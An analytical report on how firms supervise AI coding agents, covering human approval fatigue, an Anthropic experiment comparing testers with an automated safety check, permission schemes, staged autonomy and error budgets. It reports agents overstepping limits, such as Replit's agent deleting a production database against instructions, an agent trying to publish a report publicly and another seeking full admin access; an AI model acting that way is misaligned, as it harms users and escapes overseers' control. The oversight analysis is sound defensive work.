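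Bainbridge also pointed out that firms install automation because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check it. If a computer weighs more information than a person can, and faster, the person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Someone who asks an agent to repair software they don't understand has this problem with every command it proposes. People also lose skills they no longer use. Bainbridge therefore thought the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might need the most spending on training operators.

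*Ironies of Automation* based its argument on other people's studies. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested part of that argument with 40 people on a simple flight simulator. In four half-hour sessions, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions and missed some of them. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

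After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures. When monitoring was their only task, participants noticed failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. So they neglected the automation when its reliability was constant and they had other work to do. Most users of a coding agent are in the same position, since the agent is usually right and they are busy working on a project.

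Researchers call this decline in checking automation complacency. A related problem, automation bias, is relying on an automated aid in place of one's own judgement, which leads people to miss problems the aid didn't flag and to follow wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on both and concluded that attention plays a central role in each. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. A firm therefore can't expect much from a memo telling staff to read prompts carefully, and adding a second approver may help less than expected.

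### Clinicians who defer to AI

Medicine offers good recent evidence on automation bias, because researchers can compare each decision with an agreed diagnosis. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 clinicians, from junior residents to professors, on 100 images of ears. Three months later they diagnosed the same images again, this time with predictions from an AI system that was right about 95 of them. Their accuracy on the main diagnosis rose from 64% to 90%.

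The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and in 79% of those cases they adopted the AI's answer. Of the answers they adopted, 96% were correct. But a reviewer is most useful when the AI is wrong. The published counts imply that the clinician was initially right and the AI wrong in 41 to 46 assessments. In 13 of them, or about three in ten, the clinician gave up the correct diagnosis.

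People don't always give the same answer twice, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. But clinicians abandoned a correct first diagnosis only about 4% of the time when the AI agreed with it. The AI's disagreement probably explains most of the difference.

The clinicians were also less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 95% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right only 32% of the time, so in this test their overrides added more errors than they corrected. The test made careful review difficult, though. Clinicians saw single still images without any explanation or confidence score from the AI, and they typically spent three seconds on each.

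*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) describes an experiment by Kücking and colleagues in which 223 physicians and nurses assessed wounds. Correct AI advice raised the odds of a correct decision about tenfold, and wrong advice made people less accurate. Those with more work experience were less likely to follow wrong advice. The professors in the ear study also deferred less than the residents, adopting 66% of the AI's conflicting answers compared with about 82%. Experience seems to help but doesn't fully protect anyone. A firm should probably have an agent's work reviewed by people who could do it themselves.

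### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment comparing its automated check with human review, before making the check the default on most of its plans. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did not run it.

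Only 143 testers refused, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often one caught a command that the other allowed, which is enough to fill in a table:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table suggests that human reviewers would catch few of the commands that the check misses. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Adding these testers to the check would have reduced the number of missed commands from 116 to 110. The testers would have caught about 16 rather than 6 if their mistakes had been independent of the check's. Some commands presumably looked harmless to both. But many testers may have seen the same few commands, in which case one or two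 unusual commands could account for the overlap.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance did not change. Part of this fall may reflect differences between testers, because those who click quickly may also reach 50 prompts sooner. Anthropic calls the general problem approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved so many dangerous commands, since they approved about 83% even early in a session.

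The experiment may underestimate what employees would catch. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code or customers of their own to lose. An engineer has more reason to read a command when it could delete the company's only copy of its accounts. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. Anthropic didn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check stopped in this experiment. The check missed 17% of real overeager actions in March, compared with 11% of the commands here. It may have improved since, or the commands written for the study may have been easier to recognise.

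The gap remains large even allowing for considerable doubt about the figures. With 1,053 testers, the margin of error is only about two percentage points. If a firm's own engineers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss 59% of them. The software developer Simon Willison would like independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hijacking, but he readily accepted that the check is better than constant human approval. He also pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it.

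These results are far worse than the one-in-ten failure rate that HSE assumes for plant operators responding to an alarm. An alarm already indicates that something is wrong, but an approval prompt for a dangerous command looks much like the many harmless prompts before it.

### Approvals in real use

Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. The figure alone is weak evidence for Anthropic's interpretation, that many users are clicking by reflex, because a perfect reviewer might approve even more. If five actions in 10,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only those would refuse 0.05% of prompts. Users refuse about 3%, sixty times as many, probably mostly for reasons that have little to do with danger, such as preferring a different approach.

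Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, which suggests that the same people read and object when they have something they can judge. But people can reasonably disagree with a safe plan, so the difference between 39% and 3% doesn't measure how much better they are at spotting danger in plans.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without an approval prompt. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or Node program, which in practice allows it to do almost anything. Sixty-two per cent of users had at some point turned off prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off. Engineers may therefore be letting agents act without approval even where their firm's policy requires a person to approve every step.

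*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Missing or poorly informed human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions. In 31, including some of the 80, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. Prompts typically show a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

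The automated check also did better in Anthropic's comparison of real sessions. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, against 2.4% of those with the check. All the sessions came from customers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if its severity score was at least 7. The check did better at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

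These users chose how to supervise their agents, so the two groups may have been doing different work. If users follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves, manually approved sessions will include more work that could cause serious harm, and will look worse even if the reviewers are good.

The advantage is also smaller than the experiment would predict. Testers missed 86.4% of dangerous commands and the check missed 11%. If both groups of users had faced the same dangers and the experiment's miss rates applied, the rate of harm with the check should have been

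6.3% × 11 / 86.4 ≈ 0.8%

The observed 2.4% is three times as high. Real users may be better reviewers than the testers were, real dangers may be harder for the check to recognise, or the way Anthropic's systems flagged sessions may have distorted the comparison. The check did better in both the experiment and the real sessions, but a firm that switches to it may not cut serious harm by 87%.

### Watching instead of approving

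A more hopeful account of human oversight comes from a study of agent autonomy that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users of its coding agent, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

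Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work as a whole, stepping in when something goes wrong. The company argues that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also found that the software practitioners it studied set limits in advance, followed the work as it happened or checked the result afterwards, depending on the risk, their trust in the agent and how much time they had.

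Watching plausibly works better than approving, but an interruption rate doesn't show how many dangerous actions people stop. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), then because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of these interruptions may have prevented harm, but most sound like ordinary help. The users who reach 750 sessions may also have been more attentive from the start than those who gave up.

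A person watching an agent can't prevent harm that happens in an instant. A typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, and an agent can delete a database in less time than that. The person has a better chance of noticing when the agent spends half an hour rewriting the wrong part of a program. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test the result before releasing it. People can't test an email to a client this way before an agent sends it.

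People also seem to be less involved in harder tasks. Among agents built by Anthropic's customers, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model used to classify the actions sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

An agent can partly make up for the limits of human review by asking for help. Anthropic's agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on those complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. Asking only helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, so it doesn't prevent confident mistakes, such as cancelling the wrong job.

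### How tolerance rises without a decision

When a reviewer approves a dangerous action, usually nothing terrible happens, and an organisation can learn the wrong lesson from that. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this pattern in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the American space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Hot gas had burned through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had found damaged rings after several earlier flights, although the design allowed for no damage. Each time, they analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and the flights continued. They then judged new damage against the damage they had already accepted.

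Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, managers mostly followed the rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. The level of risk that the space agency tolerated rose without anyone deciding to raise it. The shuttles' record was less reassuring than it seemed, because 24 flights without a disaster are compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per flight, by the calculation used for clean trials.

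The same thing can happen with agents. Suppose one in 20 of the dangerous actions that get past a reviewer does real damage. The chance that ten in a row do none is

0.95^10 ≈ 60%

So more often than not, a team's first ten such actions will end harmlessly. An engineer who has approved a type of command many times without trouble clicks "don't ask again". Colleagues copy the setting, and a year later the whole team works that way. Each step seems reasonable compared with the one before, but nobody has compared the latest arrangement with the limit the firm originally intended. AISI similarly kept relying on a judgement about open internet access that it had made for less capable models.

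Experience can be a good reason to relax a limit, provided the firm has counted every action that went beyond the agent's authority. The count should include harmless actions, because people learn to ignore them. The firm can then compare the total with a limit it wrote down beforehand. Without a written limit, staff will tend to judge this month's misbehaviour against last month's.

### Forms of review that hold up better

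The simplest improvement is to ask people less often. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, one of them dangerous, and a reviewer refuses dangerous actions 17% of the time in the first 50 prompts and 5% of the time after that, roughly as Anthropic's testers did. If the reviewer sees every action, the chance of refusing the dangerous one is

0.1 × 17% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.2%

If a filter sends only the 50 riskiest actions to the reviewer, and these include the dangerous one 90% of the time, the chance is

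0.9 × 17% = 15.3%

The reviewer does a tenth of the work and is about two and a half times as likely to stop the dangerous action. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also finds that escalating every action is less safe than escalating some, but it bases this on a mathematical model of reviewers who tire, not on tests with people. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has told the US government that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to human reviewers. The same document cites a Google DeepMind warning that attackers may deliberately tire reviewers out, which is another reason to limit the number of review requests.

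Even 15% is poor, so the prompts need to be better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which exceeded what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any money, data or recipient involved. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions, more than four times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused.

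Plain language may explain some of that difference, but the tasks were also easier. Participants saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third were for something the user hadn't requested, so they had good reason to stay alert. Some of the approvals were sensible. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and a call that the user has knowingly approved is hard to describe as misbehaviour. If that call is excluded, the group blocked 68% of the unrequested actions.

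In a second group, a model reviewed the actions first. It sent ten to the user, including all seven that went too far, and users approved those seven 46% of the time. If a firm never wants a certain kind of action, its check should block the action instead of asking. Anthropic's check does this for sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who still wants to send them has to leave the automated mode or run the command personally.

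Letting people write their own rules in advance worked worst. Yan asked a third group to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only 97 of 245 cases, or 40%. The difference from the first group was statistically reliable, but the difference from the second may be due to chance, and Yan had assigned some of the third group's members without randomisation. People in all three groups reported a high degree of control, so reviewers' sense of control is poor evidence that they are catching much.

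Reviewing a plan before work starts also seems promising, because users reject plans far more often than single actions. A plan explains the purpose of the work in words a manager can follow, and the reviewer has only one to read. But an agent can depart from its plan, and the plan may omit a dangerous step, so a firm would still need to block actions outside the approved plan. Checking individual actions has a similar gap, since *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one that runs.

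For actions that do need a person's attention, the 1993 flight experiment suggests assigning a reviewer who has no other tasks at the time, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit suggests keeping shifts short. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI to keep their skills. It also recommends against using reviewers who benefit when the agent's output is approved. An engineer with a deadline would not qualify, because approving the agent's request to continue helps them meet it.

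A firm can also measure its own reviewers by repeating Anthropic's experiment on a small scale. It could occasionally replace the text of a prompt with a dangerous command, make sure approving it does nothing, and record whether staff approve it. Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often to keep its operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. Telling staff in advance that some prompts are tests should reduce that problem, and might make them read the others more carefully. With 100 test prompts, the margin of error would be at most ten percentage points. If staff refuse 20 of them, the firm should use an 80% miss rate for human review when it calculates its residual rate.

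## Deciding when to give agents more autonomy

After an agent has worked for a few months without serious trouble, its owner usually wants to give it longer tasks and check it less often. A previously tolerable rate of misbehaviour may then be far too high, even if the agent is as reliable as before.

### How risk grows over a long run

Suppose an agent makes a misstep once in 1,000 actions on average. If missteps are independent, the formula for at least one event gives:

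| Actions in a run | Chance of at least one misstep | Rate needed to keep that chance at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | about 1 in 1,000,000 |

Removing supervision makes the jump in risk larger. If an engineer watches the 100-action runs and stops half of the missteps, at least one takes effect in about 5% of runs. If the firm then lets the agent take 1,000 actions overnight with nobody watching, at least one takes effect in 63% of runs.

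Mistakes can do more harm in one run of 1,000 actions than in ten runs of 100, even though the average number of mistakes is the same. Somebody can inspect the result of each short run and throw it away, whereas in a long run the agent can build on its mistake for hundreds of actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used Claude to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error turned up before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

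In the same study, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It renamed the administrator account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Someone checking after ten turns would probably have noticed the problem.

Saving the agent's state at intervals only partly replaces checking on it. Restoring the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

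It is less clear whether an agent's failure rate changes during a run. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that agents fail at a roughly constant rate for each minute a person would need to do the task. If so, an agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would complete 99% of tasks only if they were shorter than nine minutes. Ord has since concluded that the rate probably declines as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates for tasks of different lengths can't establish this, because pooling easy and hard tasks can make a constant or rising rate look like a falling one.

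Zhao also ran four experiments with two open models, comparing their accuracy on the same steps in a task and in a version with twice as many steps. In all four, the models were less accurate on those steps in the longer version, apparently in large part because the prompt contained longer lists. A firm that tests its agent on short tasks may therefore underestimate how often the agent makes mistakes even at the start of a long one.

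Other results are mixed. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. If errors were independent, the model would have completed 33% of tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22%. However, the average across all ten models tested fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, which is higher than the 34% or so that the same formula predicts. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reasonably treats independent errors as a starting assumption, and warns that long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong.

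These studies measure failed tasks, but misbehaviour also depends on how often an agent has the chance to break a safety rule. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) calculates risk from the number of such chances. If an agent has a 1% probability of breaking a rule each time, one that reads 1,000 files but has only three chances has a 3% risk of a violation. One that sends 50 emails to clients, each of which could break a rule, has a 39% risk in a much shorter run. Long runs add another risk because agents compress their earlier history to save space. *The Horizon Gap* notes that the compressed version may omit a safety instruction that hasn't mattered yet.

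### Many copies at once

Suppose a firm reduces an agent's risk of failure to 1% per run and then runs 100 copies. If the copies fail independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails. If they always fail together, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail at once. The average number of failures is one in both cases, but 100 failures at once are much harder to repair. Google's guidance for engineers, *Embracing Risk*, likewise distinguishes a constant low rate of failures from an occasional full outage, even when both produce the same number of errors.

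Real agents fall between these extremes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 versions of one program, using various models and three programming languages. They ran each version on the same million test cases. Two or more versions failed on the same test case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

Combining versions still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single versions to 131 for groups of three that decided by majority vote. If the versions had failed independently at the same average rate, each group would have failed less than once on average. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, so clearer instructions might help more than a fourth version.

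Buying models from several suppliers doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, so the problem may not shrink as models improve.

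Agents that share files or messages can also pass errors on. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, describe this with a number k, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If k stays constant and below one, each original failure leads to a total of

1 / (1 - k)

failures. That is two when k is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. At one or above, the average total has no limit until the agents run out of things to damage. Telukunta and colleagues recommend dividing agents into isolated groups, so that a cascade can't grow larger than its group.

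### Sorting actions by what they could damage

Most organisations that limit agents' autonomy do so by type of action. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a typical scheme for agents that manage cloud software. "Staging" is a copy of the live system used for testing.

| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person decides whether to adopt it |
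| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notice | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Denied |

An approval covers one exact command and expires, so the agent can't reuse it for something else. When an agent moves to a more important system, it is given less autonomy, regardless of its record.

Google also adjusts the limit to circumstances. *AI in SRE*, the company's own account by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes AI Operator, an agent that responds to faults in Google's live services. The agent acts alone on minor incidents, but a person must accept its proposals for critical operations. Separate software checks each proposed action against current conditions, because diverting traffic away from a group of servers may be harmless on a quiet night but dangerous at a regional peak. If the risk looks high, the software blocks the action until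 a person approves it. *AI in SRE* reports that AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, but not how often it was wrong.

Individual engineers make similar distinctions. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed customers on behalf of Anthropic, the vendor, which chose to publish their accounts. Chad Kunsman of the payroll company Gusto uses the automated check for most work but verifies each step personally when a session touches production infrastructure. Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, leaves agents running overnight on research with a measurable goal, but reviews the comments agents write on colleagues' code before they go out.

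Sorting fails when harmless actions combine to cause harm. For example, an agent allowed to read a customer list and save files in a shared folder could expose the list if the folder is public. Sorting may also fail to limit repetition, so a scheme that allows a $20 refund may allow 5,000 of them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* therefore proposes capping the number of changes an agent can make in a given period. A cap also helps when many copies of an agent make the same mistake, provided that it covers all the copies together.

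### Absolute prohibitions

Unlike an approval requirement, a prohibition stays in place even if the agent has a good record or a reviewer is willing to approve the action. Engineers at Nuro block recursive deletion, which removes a folder and everything inside it. Evan Magnussen of the healthcare company Garner Health set the automated check never to approve messages to other people.

Banning one way for an agent to share information may leave others open. When an agent at Anthropic failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A rule against emailing reports to outsiders would not have prevented this. Anthropic says its automated check stopped the agent, but the check sometimes misses dangerous actions, so fixed permissions would enforce a ban more reliably.

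Google goes further and requires that no single tool be able to take down its live services, whoever uses it. The software that carries out traffic changes applies the same capacity checks to people and agents. This seems the best form of prohibition where a firm has the resources for it, since engineers can also type the wrong command.

### Staged release

Organisations can give agents autonomy gradually, just as many firms release new software to a few users first. An AI agent at Google starts by proposing actions for people to approve. It may act alone on a well-defined type of incident once it has shown a sustained, statistically significant success rate against fixes that human experts have verified. Google repeats these tests every night on recent incidents, but hasn't published the success rate it requires.

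Anthropic made its automated check the default for individuals and teams but kept it optional for large organisations at first, to give their administrators time to review the change. The announcement describes the evidence for the change but does not specify what result would lead Anthropic to reverse it.

An early stage can easily be too small to reveal a rare problem. Suppose a firm lets an agent act alone on 5% of its 50,000 monthly actions. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, there is a 78% chance that none will occur in the first month. The firm might then let the agent act alone on all 50,000, and have an average of five dangerous actions a month. Managers also tend to start with easy work, so success at one stage is weak evidence about the next.

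Staging is much better at containing failures that hit many copies at once. If an update has a fault that affects every copy that receives it, a firm that has updated only 5% of its copies has a twentieth of the damage to repair. Starting again at 5% after each change of model is tedious, but it is probably the cheapest protection against such a fault.

### Error budgets

Site reliability engineering, Google's discipline for keeping large services running, allows teams a set amount of failure. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets a target for an imaginary game service that 99.9% of requests succeed. If players make a million requests in four weeks, the team has a budget of 1,000 errors. After more errors than that, the team stops releasing changes, apart from urgent and security fixes, until the service meets its target again. A single incident that uses more than a fifth of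 the budget requires a formal review and at least one top-priority repair.

Telukunta and colleagues propose a budget for the number of dangerous actions an agent may take. If an agent takes 50,000 actions a month and the target is for 99.99% of them not to be dangerous, the budget would be five dangerous actions a month. The organisation would give the agent more freedom while plenty of the budget remains, return work to human review as the budget shrinks, and stop expanding the agent's freedom when it is gone.

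With a budget this small, chance has a large effect on whether an agent exceeds it. If dangerous actions are independent, an agent that averages five a month will exceed its budget in 38% of months. The rule is better at detecting large changes, since an agent that averages ten will exceed the budget in 93% of months and one that averages 2.5 in only 4%. A firm could reduce false alarms by counting over a longer period, but it would then take longer to notice that an agent had got worse.

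A budget is no use against rare disasters, because if a firm tolerates one serious event in ten years, the budget will look healthy until the day the event happens. Counting all events equally is also a mistake. In its guidance, Google contrasts profile pictures that fail to load with a fault that shows one user's private contacts to another, and says that shutting down the whole service would be appropriate in the second case. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* calls perfect reliability the wrong target for almost everything, but makes exceptions for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes.

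People can also weaken a budget. A team that wants more autonomy for its agent has a reason not to look hard for misbehaviour, which is why Google has its monitoring system do the counting rather than the team. Google also lets a team loosen its target if it is struggling to launch new features. That may be sensible for a photo service, but for an agent it could turn every overspent budget into a higher tolerated rate. The person who wants to give the agent more autonomy should therefore not be able to change the target.

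Stopping also causes problems. Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing features during a freeze, the changes pile up and almost inevitably cause a series of broken releases once the freeze ends. Returning gradually to human review avoids some of this, provided the firm still has enough reviewers.

### When agents exceed the limit

Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) found that 74% of organisations that had put an AI agent into use to communicate with customers had at some point shut it down or rolled it back because of a governance failure. The most common reason was exposure of personal or customer data, at 31%, followed by false statements or risk to the brand. Sinch, which sells messaging and voice services to businesses, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries.

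The press release from Sinch (2026) presents this as 74% of all enterprises, but only 62% of respondents had agents in use, so the share of the whole sample would be about 46%.

Among organisations that described their guardrails as fully mature, the figure was 81%. In the same press release, Daniel Morris, Sinch's chief product officer, argues that "if governance was the fix, the most mature teams would roll back less". He also interprets the figure as a sign that these teams see failures sooner.

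The survey doesn't show whether organisations with mature guardrails have more failures or just notice more of them. If withdrawals are independent, the 81% rate among these organisations implies about 1.66 withdrawals each, which is 23% more than the 1.35 implied by the 74% rate. That would mean 23% more failures if they notice the same share of failures as everybody else, but nearly 40% fewer if they notice twice the share. There is some evidence that what respondents know affects their answers. In Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), 77% of technical leaders reported a withdrawal, compared with 69% of business leaders.

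Sinch doesn't discuss some possible explanations. The question was whether an organisation had ever withdrawn an agent, so some may have improved their guardrails because of the withdrawal. Organisations with mature guardrails may run more agents. They may also withdraw an agent over a smaller problem, which would be a success for governance.

Better detection probably explains part of the difference, but the 81% is hard to reconcile with any claim that good governance makes withdrawals rare. A more useful measure would be how much harm the agents did before somebody stopped them. *Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Are Scoped Correctly. Two-Thirds Haven't Actually Checked*, a Compare the Cloud article that seems to describe the EMA survey, reports that only 32% of organisations can automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes.

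A firm that withdraws an agent also needs people to take over its work. In Sinch's survey, 35% of respondents named extra work for human support staff as the main consequence of a failure. If the firm has already moved those staff elsewhere, it may keep a bad agent running because it has no alternative.

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, after he had told it to make no changes. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said this should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically keep development databases separate from production ones, and that it was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan. Separating the databases limits the damage a mistake can do, which protects customers even if the agent ignores instructions as often as before.

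After Apollo Research's attacks, Anthropic improved its automated check mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved check caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

Anthropic has also described near misses involving agents used by its own staff. One agent tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 computing units and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. Another needed read-only access to billing but tried to get full administrative control. The check blocked both. Anthropic doesn't say whether either case led to a new rule. Such cases should prompt a firm to ask why the agent had those powers.

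### Holding back or going ahead

Refusing to give agents autonomy can be expensive. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes two opposite mistakes: having a costly engineer do repetitive work that an agent could do safely, and giving an agent work that is hard to verify or could cause widespread damage. The first is easier to overlook because organisations don't write incident reports about unnecessary manual work.

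Suppose staff make 20 mistakes a month that cost $1,000 each, and an agent working alone would make eight. Each month the firm waits for more evidence before letting the agent work alone costs it $12,000 in extra mistakes, besides wages. When a service is down, even the minutes an agent spends waiting for approval may be costly. Google expects AI to increase its volume of code changes up to fourfold, and people can't review four times as much code with the same care.

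An agent can be useful without acting alone. Google reports that AI suggestions about the cause of an incident cut the average time to bring it under control by 10%, and that automatically assembled dashboards cut it by about 44% for the incidents they cover. People still made the decisions in both cases. A fair estimate of the value of autonomy should therefore compare an autonomous agent with one that assists people, rather than with people working without an agent.

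The argument for refusing some powers altogether is strongest where a single failure could outweigh years of savings. Suppose the agent in the example could also cause a $50 million loss that the staff could not. The savings of $12,000 a month justify that risk only if its chance is below

12,000 / 50,000,000 ≈ 1 in 4,200 a month

By the rule of three, the firm would need about 12,500 months, or more than 1,000 years, without such a loss to show this. A supplier could pool its customers' records to reach that total sooner, but the records aren't independent if the customers all run copies of the same model.

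Defenders of autonomy can fairly reply that people cause disasters too, and that firms don't require 1,000 years of evidence before trusting a new database administrator. If staff could also cause the $50 million loss, the firm should compare the two risks, and the agent might turn out to be safer. This argument is weaker when the agent works much faster than a person or runs in many copies, because a single misjudgement can then do far more damage before anyone notices.

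The firm can often avoid having to settle this argument by making the action reversible. If a bank holds every large payment for a day, a clerk can cancel a mistaken transfer the next morning. If a firm's database keeps deleted records for a month, it can restore anything the agent deletes by mistake. The firm can then tolerate a measured rate of mistakes in work that it would otherwise have had to keep from the agent. For harms that no delay or backup can undo, such as publishing a patient's medical records, it should withhold the power from the agent and write down what evidence would change its mind.
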